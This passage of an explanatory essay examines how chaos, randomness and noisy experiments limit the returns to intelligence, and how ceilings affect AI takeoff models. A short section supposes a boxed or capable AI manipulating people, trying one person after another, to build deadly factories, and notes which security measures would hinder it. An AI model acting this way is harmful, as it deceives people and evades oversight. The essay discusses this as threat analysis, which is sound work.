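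Later in 1990, William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method on a real object, a thin metal ribbon that bent and swayed chaotically in a magnetic field. They got it to repeat a regular motion by making small, well-timed changes to the field. They only had to predict the ribbon's response to the next small change, not its chaotic path far ahead.

Turbulence is much more complicated than the motion of a ribbon, because a flowing liquid can move in far more ways. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the theory of control to a turbulent flow along a wall. It uses opposition control, in which sensors detect motion near the wall and a controller blows or sucks fluid through the wall to oppose it. The aim is to reduce drag, which does not require knowing where each eddy will be.

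The weather is also partly controllable, since people can seed clouds to encourage rain. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to change their actions every day in response to the growing uncertainty. They would also need enough seeding aircraft, or some stronger means, in the right places. The main obstacle here may be a lack of power to intervene rather than a lack of intelligence, although a more intelligent agent might find cheaper ways to do it.

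### Plans that need less prediction

AI Impacts describes a kind of story that chaos does rule out. A superintelligence locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. Such a plan needs a long series of exact predictions about people, and at least one of them will depend on something chaotic. Even if each of 20 predictions had a 90% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only 12% of the time.

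But a capable agent with the same goal would have no reason to choose that plan. Like the fraudster, it could try one person after another. It would need many opportunities and failures that don't raise the alarm, but it wouldn't need to predict how any particular conversation would go. Security measures that limit the number of attempts or make failures visible would therefore hinder it more than people's unpredictability would.

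Keeping options open is another substitute for prediction. Suppose that two technologies are equally likely to become the industry standard. A firm can prepare a product for either at a cost of €10 million, and the right product will earn €30 million and the wrong one nothing. Choosing one now gives an average profit of €5 million, while preparing both guarantees €10 million. If the firm can wait a year to see which technology wins, and the delay reduces earnings to €24 million, it makes €14 million. Perfect foresight would give €20 million, so it is worth €15 million to a firm that has to choose one technology now but only €6 million to a firm that can wait.

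Flexibility reduces the advantage of a better forecaster, so it can help people keep up with AI. But it also takes intelligence to notice that the firm could wait, or to make waiting possible. Greater skill can therefore still help in designing plans that don't depend on forecasts, even when forecasting has reached its ceiling.

Agents can also make their surroundings more predictable. Farmers who build irrigation channels need to know less about next month's rain. Traffic can behave chaotically, as AI Impacts notes, and city planners try to keep it flowing smoothly rather than predict each jam. A company can sign a long-term contract for its electricity instead of forecasting the price. Much of the predictability of modern life comes from work like this, and nobody knows how much more an intelligent agent with enough resources could create. However, people with opposing aims may work just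 as hard to stay unpredictable.

### Absolute and relative advantage

An absolute advantage is an improvement in the result itself, such as more patients cured, while a relative advantage is an improvement over a rival. If a hospital's diagnoses become 1% more accurate, about 1% more of its patients benefit. But a company whose bid for a contract is 1% better than its rival's can win the whole contract. People could therefore be close to the ceiling at some task and still lose most contests to an AI system that was slightly closer.

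Small advantages decide contests most reliably when there are many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round loses a single round almost as often as they win it. Their chance of winning a majority of rounds is 63% over 11 rounds, 84% over 101, and more than 99.9% over 1,001.

The size of the stakes can matter as much as skill. Suppose a newcomer has 10 units of some resource and an established rival has 90. They play rounds for equal stakes until one of them has everything.

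| Newcomer's chance of winning a round | Chance of taking everything, 1 unit a round | Chance of taking everything, 10 units a round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 34% | 12% |
| 55% | 87% | 21% |
| 60% | 98% | 34% |

A newcomer with an edge of five percentage points overcomes a ninefold disadvantage in resources when the stakes are small, but will probably lose when they are large, because a single early defeat is fatal. The more skilful side therefore gains from a long series of small contests, and the side with more resources gains from forcing an early, decisive one. People facing a more capable rival have a better chance if they can act while it is still weak than if they notice it only after it has won a thousand small rounds.

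Real rivals can refuse further rounds, form alliances, change the rules, or copy whatever makes the winner successful. Copying is easiest when the advantage comes from something others can see, such as a new product, and hardest when it comes from thousands of slightly better decisions that outsiders can't observe.

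## How randomness limits AI research and other science

A research laboratory also makes thousands of decisions, such as which ideas to try and when to believe a result. Randomness affects some steps of research much more than others.

| Step | What is random | What is hard to compute | What takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | Almost nothing | Finding a good idea among a vast number of possible ones | Reading and thinking, which AI can speed up |
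| Choosing among them | Outcomes that depend on facts nobody has measured | Working out what a known mechanism will do | Small pilot experiments |
| Running experiments | Accidents and faulty equipment | Very little | Training models, growing cells, following patients |
| Reading the results | Noise between runs, animals or patients | Separating several possible causes | Repeating the experiment |

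In AI research, even choosing what to try is mostly a problem of computation. A training run is a calculation, so its code, data and random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in the run) almost completely determine the result. But the quickest way to get that result is usually to do the run. In biology, an outcome often depends on unmeasured facts about a cell or a patient, which no calculation can supply.

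### How much better choice can add

Suppose a laboratory picks ideas at random from a large pool in which 10% would work. A hundred experiments would then produce ten successes on average. If the laboratory could pick only ideas that work, all hundred would succeed, ten times as many. If it could pick well enough for half to succeed, it would get five times as many. In general, if a share p of the ideas would work, picking better ideas can multiply the number of successes by at most 1/p.

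A small pool of ideas lowers the limit further. If the pool holds only 100 ideas, ten of them good, and the laboratory can run 20 experiments, choosing at random would find two good ideas on average and choosing perfectly would find all ten. The gain is only fivefold because there are no more good ideas for the other ten experiments to find.

The tenfold limit applies to the number of successes, and the limit on their total value is much higher if a few successes matter far more than the rest. Suppose that 100 ideas in a pool of 1,000 would work, and that 99 of these are worth one unit each and the last is worth 100. A random experiment is worth about 0.2 units on average, so someone who could recognise the best idea at once would gain about 500 times as much from the first experiment.

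In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of which experiment to run matters for an AI research agent, a system that writes and runs its own experiments. The agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs but ran only one. A score of 1 means the agent matched the best published result.

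| How the agent chose the program to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model compared the candidates | 0.711 |
| A language model also ran short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Perfect choice, using the scores the agent could see | 0.748 |
| Perfect choice, using the hidden test scores | 0.759 |

For the last two rows, the researchers ran every candidate and did not count the extra time. Choosing by pilot experiments achieved 60% of the possible gain over random choice, leaving 40%. The possible gain was measured by using the hidden scores to pick the best next step each time, and a chooser who looked further ahead might do better. Both language-model methods also saved time, reaching the random agent's final score in about 15 hours.

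In a separate test on pairs of candidates, three leading models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. GPT-5 reached 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments, 83% with thirty minutes, and only 84% with four hours. As with the rain sensor, a little new information helped more than further reasoning about the old information, though additional experiments added less and less.

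### Better ideas

The limit on choosing from a given pool of ideas no longer applies when a researcher adds better ideas to it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to propose changes to the training of other small language models. They compared it with GPT-6 Sol, a leading general-purpose model, which could read the records of 300 earlier experiments. Each model proposed four changes in each of 60 situations, and the researchers tested them all.

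The trained model's proposals made the small models worse more often than GPT-6 Sol's did (39.2% compared with 29.6%), but their average gain was larger (17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text compared with 6.2).

Choosing better among GPT-6 Sol's proposals could not have closed this gap. Since at most 70.4% of them helped, perfect choice could have raised the number of successes by at most 42%. Always picking the best of its four proposals would have gained 11.3 thousandths on average, still less than the trained model gained without any selection.

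There is also a limit to how good ideas can get, because some training method must be the best possible for a given amount of data and computing power. We can't tell how far away that limit is from how often today's ideas work.

### Telling a real gain from a lucky run

If a laboratory trains the same model twice with different random seeds, the scores differ slightly. To find out whether a change helps, researchers need enough runs with and without it for the average difference to stand out from this noise. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm (each of the two versions) is

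n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the size of the effect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Together they make n about 15.7 times (σ/δ)².

The costs below are based on an example from Lin and colleagues, a model with 486 million parameters. Training it takes about 45 hours of processor time, or $640 at their prices.

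| Size of effect compared with noise | Runs per arm | Cost of both arms |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 4 | $5,000 |
| Equal | 16 | $20,000 |
| Half | 63 | $81,000 |
| A quarter | 251 | $321,000 |
| A tenth | 1,570 | $2 million |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* by training each of five small language models three times. The standard deviations ranged from 0.003 to 0.006 bits per byte. The trained model's average gain of 0.017 in Lin and colleagues' experiment is about three times the largest of these, so a few runs would be enough to confirm a gain of that size. A gain of 0.0013 would be a quarter of the typical standard deviation, and confirming it would take about 250 runs per arm.

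One way to reduce the number of runs needed is to pair them, giving both versions the same seed and order of training data. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, most of the noise cancels, and 25 pairs compare the versions as precisely as 250 unpaired runs of each. But a small change early in training can make the two runs diverge widely, so a shared seed doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

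Another is to remove noise from the measurement. If three quarters of the variance comes from testing each model on too few questions, a much longer test cuts the number of training runs needed by almost three quarters. Researchers can also test many changes together. If they switch each of ten changes on or off at random in each of 500 runs, every run provides evidence about all ten, whereas ten separate comparisons of 500 runs each would take 5,000. This works well only if the changes don't interfere with one another.

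Adaptive designs use fewer runs on poor ideas. A laboratory with 16 ideas could give each one 16 runs, drop the worse half, give the remaining eight 32 more runs each, and keep halving the ideas and doubling the runs until it has compared the last two. This takes 1,024 runs in total, and the last two ideas get 240 each. Giving all 16 ideas 240 runs would take 3,840. But the laboratory may drop the best idea early. If that idea beats the others by a quarter of the standard deviation of a single run's result, it has about a one in six chance of being dropped in the first round.

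The error from the remaining noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. A more intelligent analyst with the same ten runs can't recover a difference that the noise has hidden. Looking for larger effects is often better, since doubling the effect helps as much as quadrupling the runs.

### Predicting results before the experiment

Researchers could skip many experiments if they could predict the results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. In their test, BrainBench, 171 neuroscientists and 15 language models had to pick the original from two versions of a journal abstract, one of which had an altered result.

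*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two ideas from AI conference papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. The model was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model of only 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two machine-learning programs would score higher.

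*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some require a number or a written explanation, so there is no simple estimate of the score that guessing would get.

| Test | Guessing | Human experts | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience results (Luo and colleagues) | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| AI ideas, 45 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | 50% | 49% | 64% |
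| AI ideas, all 1,585 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | 50% | Not tested | 77% |
| AI ideas from leaderboards (Mule and colleagues) | 50% | Not tested | 77% |
| Machine-learning programs (Zheng and colleagues) | 50% | Not tested | 62% |
| Physics, chemistry and biology (Sehwag and colleagues) | Varies | About 20% | 14–26% |

Human experts are evidently not at the ceiling in neuroscience or AI research. The evidence is stronger for neuroscience, because the AI test had only 45 pairs of ideas and the system's lead comes from seven of them. The experts' figure in that test is also a majority vote of five people, and the best expert on each topic, picked afterwards, got 60%. The weakness of the neuroscience test is that scientists write abstracts after they know the results, so the opening sentences may hint at the findings.

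Training on the task matters more here than general ability. Without it, leading models did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' pairs, and GPT-5 scored 61% on Mule and colleagues' test, well below the small trained model.

None of the tests in the table measured a ceiling. Luo and colleagues distinguish intrinsic randomness from lack of knowledge but don't estimate how much of each there is. Further training on neuroscience papers raised their models' accuracy above 81%, so 81% was not the limit. To find the ceiling, researchers would have to repeat the experiments. If the true gap between two ideas equals the noise between runs, the better idea wins a single comparison only 76% of the time, and no predictor can do better than that on average. If the gap is twice the noise, the better idea wins 92% of the time. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs with clear gaps, so the ceiling on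 their test is probably higher than on one that includes close calls.

Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each of several hundred changes would improve an AI system, with and without records of earlier experiments. If the noise follows a bell curve, even someone who knew the true average effect of a change would miss the result of a single run by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The last column gives a rough estimate of this error, based on the noise they measured.

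| What the changes were meant to improve | Average error without records | Average error with records | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on mathematics problems (percentage points) | 1.58 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Speed of a language model (tokens per second) | 13.19 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Loss of a small language model (bits per byte) | 0.0293 | 0.0203 | 0.0043 |

About half of the remaining error on the mathematics task may be unavoidable, but most of the remaining error on the other two tasks is avoidable. These estimates are rough because they assume that every changed system is as noisy as the original. Wang and colleagues measured only the original's noise, with 21 runs for mathematics but just three or four for the other tasks.

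Records of past results improved predictions more than a stronger model did. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the small-model task, and the weakest one with records ranked the changes better than the strongest one without them. More reasoning raised Claude's rank correlation with the true order only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to about 0.89. But using records without understanding them can lead to wrong predictions. A simple statistical method predicted that one change to the training algorithm would help because similar changes had helped other models. The model being changed already used that kind of algorithm, and the change made it worse, as Claude had predicted even without records.

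Research did not speed up in proportion to the improvement in predictions. When Claude could choose 24 experiments over eight rounds, records from the same environment raised the best gain it found by 15.8%. In contrast, Zheng and colleagues report that their agent reached its results six times faster by using predictions to skip weak candidates, although the predictions were right only 62% of the time. Predictions are cheap enough to make this worthwhile. In Wang and colleagues' study, scoring 16 ideas cost about $6, while a typical experiment cost $127.

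Predictors also need new experiments to stay accurate. Lin and colleagues rewarded their model for proposals that a second model, the predictor, rated as likely to work. When they never updated the predictor's records, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, because training favoured ideas that the predictor overrated. Adding real results during training kept its accuracy at 61% or more.

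Sehwag and colleagues asked experts and models to judge how predictable each experiment's outcome was. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered unpredictable and 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they judged the outcome to be. Knowing which results are predictable is valuable because a laboratory can skip those experiments. But the experts' 5% accuracy doesn't show that the outcomes they considered unpredictable are random, since those outcomes may depend on mechanisms that nobody understands yet.

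The average response of many people can be easier to predict than one person's response. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

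### From software to clinical trials

| Field | Time to test an idea | Main source of randomness | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and algorithms | Seconds to hours | Very little | Finding ideas, reviewing code |
| Chip design | Hours to days in simulation, months to make a chip | Small variations in manufacturing | Factory time, physical limits |
| Model training | Hours for small models, months for the largest | Noise between runs | Computing power |
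| Laboratory biology | Days to months | Differences between cells and animals | Time, unclear data |
| Clinical trials | Months to years | Differences between patients | Time, patients, regulation |

Software and algorithms are closest to mathematics, where AI has made fast progress, because a computer can usually check an answer quickly and get the same result each time. Chip designers can check a circuit's logic in simulation, but they have to wait for a factory to make the chip. Model training is slower and noisier, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

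The same statistics apply to clinical trials as to training runs. If a drug's effect is a quarter of the normal variation between patients, a trial needs about 250 patients in each group. Laboratories can repeat a training run whenever they have the computing power, but doctors must recruit patients and may have to follow them for years.

According to US Food and Drug Administration figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of trials, 33% pass the second and 25% to 30% pass the third. Roughly 6% therefore pass all three, so perfectly choosing which drugs to test could raise the success rate about sixteenfold. It would not make the trials much shorter, and the third phase alone takes one to four years.

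As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, though people dispute how much AI contributed to its discovery. The lack of approvals is weak evidence about a ceiling on useful intelligence, because a drug designed with 2026 models would hardly have had time to finish its trials.

### Amodei's five limits

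Amodei suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, and asking what else is scarce when intelligence is plentiful. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The essay lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

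Of the five limits, intrinsic complexity, which includes chaos, is the closest to environmental entropy. A lack of data also leaves outcomes uncertain, but new measurements can reduce that uncertainty. The other three would limit research even in a perfectly predictable world.

Results from 2025 and 2026 support several items on the list. Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments helped more than a better model, which shows how much a lack of data can matter. The wait for drug approvals reflects the speed of the outside world and of regulators. Noise between runs limits prediction, but it explains less than half of the errors on two of the three tasks above.

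Amodei also argues that these limits loosen over time. A biologist has to wait for an animal experiment in the short run, but a more intelligent one might eventually invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Amodei thinks such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

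The argument rests on past discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Successful projects often had little money. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once.

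This is reasonable evidence that ideas are a bottleneck in biology, but it doesn't establish the factor of ten. People who make one discovery get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. CRISPR also looks obvious only in hindsight, and nobody has counted the equally promising bacterial mechanisms that led nowhere. If there were many, finding the useful one earlier would have taken a lot of experiments as well as insight.

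### More code, few more releases

Humans can be a strong constraint even where randomness is weak. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) with similar developers a year earlier.

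With all three, developers recorded 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. Comparing changes with releases slightly exaggerates the drop, because the 180% figure includes agents that work alone and the 30% figure doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, developers recorded 140% more changes and released 30% more software.

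Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that code and review initially matter equally. With that elasticity, output is

Y = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human review, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%, because people can't review it any faster.

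The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months has so far not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which.

The slowdown between writing code and releasing it is not a ceiling set by randomness. AI could remove much of it by writing code that needs less review or by doing more of the reviewing and testing itself. The time people have to try new apps is harder to increase, however good the apps are.

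## What a ceiling would do to takeoff speed

AI research differs from other sciences because a better AI system can do more research on AI software, which leads to a still better system. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. A burst of rapid progress from this loop without extra chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

A feedback loop doesn't necessarily make growth accelerate. Savings at a fixed interest rate earn interest on their interest, but each doubling takes the same amount of time. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines when a feedback loop leads to accelerating growth.

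### The return parameter

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. S doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally able AI researchers. The return parameter, r, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work put into AI software so far. In the Jones model described earlier, r is λ/β, so duplicated effort and ideas that get harder to find both lower r.

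Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that the effort each month is proportional to S. If r is 1, each doubling of S takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the time stays the same. If r is above 1, the work less than doubles and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. With S starting at 1 and an initial growth rate of g,

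growth rate of S = g S^(1 − 1/r)

and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes four months.

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 months | 58 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 2.5 months | 1.4 months | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 1 month | 5 days | 1.1 years |

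The formula can't hold forever. With r at 2, the first ten doublings take 13.2 months, and the infinitely many that follow would take less than two more weeks. A ceiling is the simplest way to represent whatever stops the process.

### Adding a ceiling

Let K be the highest level that software can reach on the same chips. The growth equation becomes

dS/dt = g S^(2 − 1/r) (1 − S/K).

The last factor is close to 1 when software is far below the ceiling and falls to zero at the ceiling. Compared with growth with no ceiling, growth is 10% slower at a tenth of K, 50% slower at half of K, and 90% slower at nine tenths of K.

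The next table compares ceilings at different multiples of the starting level. It gives growth rates relative to the initial rate with no ceiling.

| Ceiling (K) | Growth at the start | Fastest growth, r = 1.2 | Fastest growth, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 6.2 | 385 |

Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million changes growth at the start by only 0.1%, but with r at 2 it makes the fastest growth about 32 times faster. A distant ceiling therefore limits the height and top speed of a takeoff far more than its start. A near ceiling can prevent the takeoff, because it slows progress more than the loop speeds it up. With r at 1.2, growth never accelerates if the ceiling is less than seven times the starting level, and with r at 2 the threshold is three times.

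This result depends on how gradually the ceiling takes effect. The factor (1 − S/K) leaves growth almost unaffected until software is within about a factor of ten of the limit. If r instead falls steadily with each tenfold gain, from 1.2 at the start to zero at a ceiling a million times higher, it reaches 1 after the first tenfold gain. Progress then stops accelerating, although the ceiling is still 100,000 times higher than the current level. Nobody knows which of these two patterns is more realistic.

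### Limits from randomness, compute, time and physics

K describes how efficiently software can use chips, which depends mostly on computation, so environmental entropy does not set it directly. Entropy instead limits what the software can achieve at a particular task. Suppose an AI that forecasts politics has a Brier score of 0.10, of which 0.08 is a floor set by randomness, and each tenfold improvement in software halves the rest. A thousandfold improvement would lower the score only to 0.0825. On a mathematics test with no floor, the same improvement would cut the error to an eighth. A software explosion could therefore transform mathematics while hardly improving political forecasts.

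Randomness can still slow the self-improvement loop, because noisy experiments take more runs to interpret. Each discovery then takes more effort but remains possible.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could affect takeoff speed more than a ceiling would. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour raises output by 41%. When r counts labour and compute together, progress in this model accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. More chips would lift this limit, so it is not a ceiling on intelligence.

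Training also takes time. If every new system needed three months of training from scratch, there could be only four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers had ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider this delay and the cost of experiments, and suggest ways around them that could still allow a runaway loop. They also think the evidence on how much research effort improves algorithms is compatible with r above 1.

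Physical limits are probably much further away. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two feedback loops besides the one in software, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps to manufacture more of them. They think such loops could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that would be 20 to 30 years of progress. The hardware loops would start more slowly, but they could continue after the software loop had levelled off.

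### Two models of takeoff

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI can do all the work of AI researchers, with the number of chips held constant. The results depend mainly on three uncertain numbers.

| Quantity | Range | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times | How fast progress is at the start |
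| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | Whether progress then accelerates |
| Distance to the limit of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | How far progress can go |

They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years. In their simulations, returns get worse as software approaches its limit.

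The distance to the limit is the least certain of the three. The estimate starts from how efficiently the human brain learns, then adds interviewees' guesses about how far software could go beyond the brain. One of the two later conceded in a comment that the uncertainty is "way bigger" than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. But it would do so only when r is high enough for software to get near the limit. If r is 0.7, raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude makes almost no difference for many years.

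The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) concentrates on research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the number of experiments that a project can run. Two numbers decide whether better taste alone can make progress accelerate. The first, m, is how many times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The second, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If chips and the rate of experiments are fixed,

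growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β).

When m is larger than β, each doubling of software comes faster than the last, which is the model's "taste-only singularity". If m is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling multiplies taste by 1.74 and the difficulty of progress by 1.41, so growth becomes 23% faster. If taste reaches its own ceiling, m falls to zero, and each further doubling makes growth 29% slower. Progress would therefore continue under a ceiling on taste, but it would stop accelerating. The limits on choosing and testing ideas from the previous section make such a ceiling plausible, but they don't show how high it is.

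The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to a loop that fizzles out and needs more chips to reach superintelligence. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity, a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance of doing so within three years. Lifland adjusts the last two figures to 30% and 60%, the latter partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy.

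In the model, AI reaches superintelligence before progress levels off at "the limits of intelligence" in the last stage. Superintelligence here means a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at almost all mental tasks. A ceiling just above superintelligence would barely affect its forecast date, but would greatly change what happened afterwards.

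In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to predict when AI will automate coding, one based on how much it speeds up engineers and one on revenue. The forecasts changed little. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was already 1.7 times faster than in the past. Even the fastest August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by then. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

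One of the new forecasts uses the old model and its settings but keeps only the simulated futures that match the recent acceleration. This revises the estimate of when takeoff might start but provides no new measurement of where it would stop.

### The case for steep diminishing returns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that science is already a self-improving system, because it produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet Chollet thinks progress has been roughly linear, because discovery and coordination both get harder. When one part of such a system speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck.

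One reply is that the scientists' brains stayed the same throughout. A discovery in physics doesn't create another physicist or make the existing ones cleverer, whereas better AI software can do both for AI researchers. Whether scientific progress is linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as with Elo ratings. But this reply doesn't answer Chollet's point about bottlenecks. If AI researchers become a thousand times faster and their experiments don't, the experiments will determine the pace of research.

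Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more limited case in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He describes the software-only singularity as a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on fixed chips and roughly fixed real-world data, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. These estimates are compatible with either outcome. They also come from human research on narrow programs that could not improve themselves.

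A third argument, made by Neil Lawrence in 2016, is that forecasts get worse further into the future, which fundamentally limits an agent's ability to make intelligent decisions. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but argues that this doesn't show that people are close to them, or that AI would take long to get from below the human level to above it.

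### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) takes human evolution as evidence that returns to better brain design did not diminish steeply in the range from apes to humans. Over a few million years, natural selection produced brains several times larger than a chimpanzee's. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection would have stopped enlarging them if the extra intelligence had brought little benefit. There is also no sign that the last improvements took far more selection than the first.

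This evidence is weaker than it looks, because individuals compete mainly with one another. If a slightly cleverer person gains status or mates at others' expense, selection will favour larger brains even if the group gains nothing. The evolutionary record also ends with humans, so returns could be high up to the human level and fall just above it. But there is no obvious reason why evolution would have stopped exactly where returns fall. It may have stopped because of constraints that a data centre doesn't have, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

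Sotala cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. Skill had in effect tripled how far ahead they could predict, so the other participants were well below the ceiling. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had described long-term political forecasting as impossible, because earlier experts had done no better than newspaper readers. The tournament doesn't refute them, since its questions covered months rather than decades, but it does show how easily people can mistake forecasters' lack of skill for unpredictability in the events themselves.

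Sotala also explains why people become experts in some fields and not in others. Weather forecasters and chess players repeatedly face similar problems and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts and parole officers often get slow feedback or none, and experience helps them much less. An AI system would face the same obstacle where feedback is slow or missing.

By this standard, AI research is a good field for developing expertise. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares it with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in two years. Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has mostly found proofs and counterexamples and has not created new fields. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, because laboratories care whether a method works and don't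 need a deep theory of why. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that several good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text and how quickly a system masters a new video game. This answers only part of the objection. As earlier sections explained, loss near its floor is a poor guide to ability, and a score can rise because a test leaked into the training data. If laboratories' measures become less reliable as systems improve, r will fall even if much better software is possible.

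### What happened in 2026

The most direct evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

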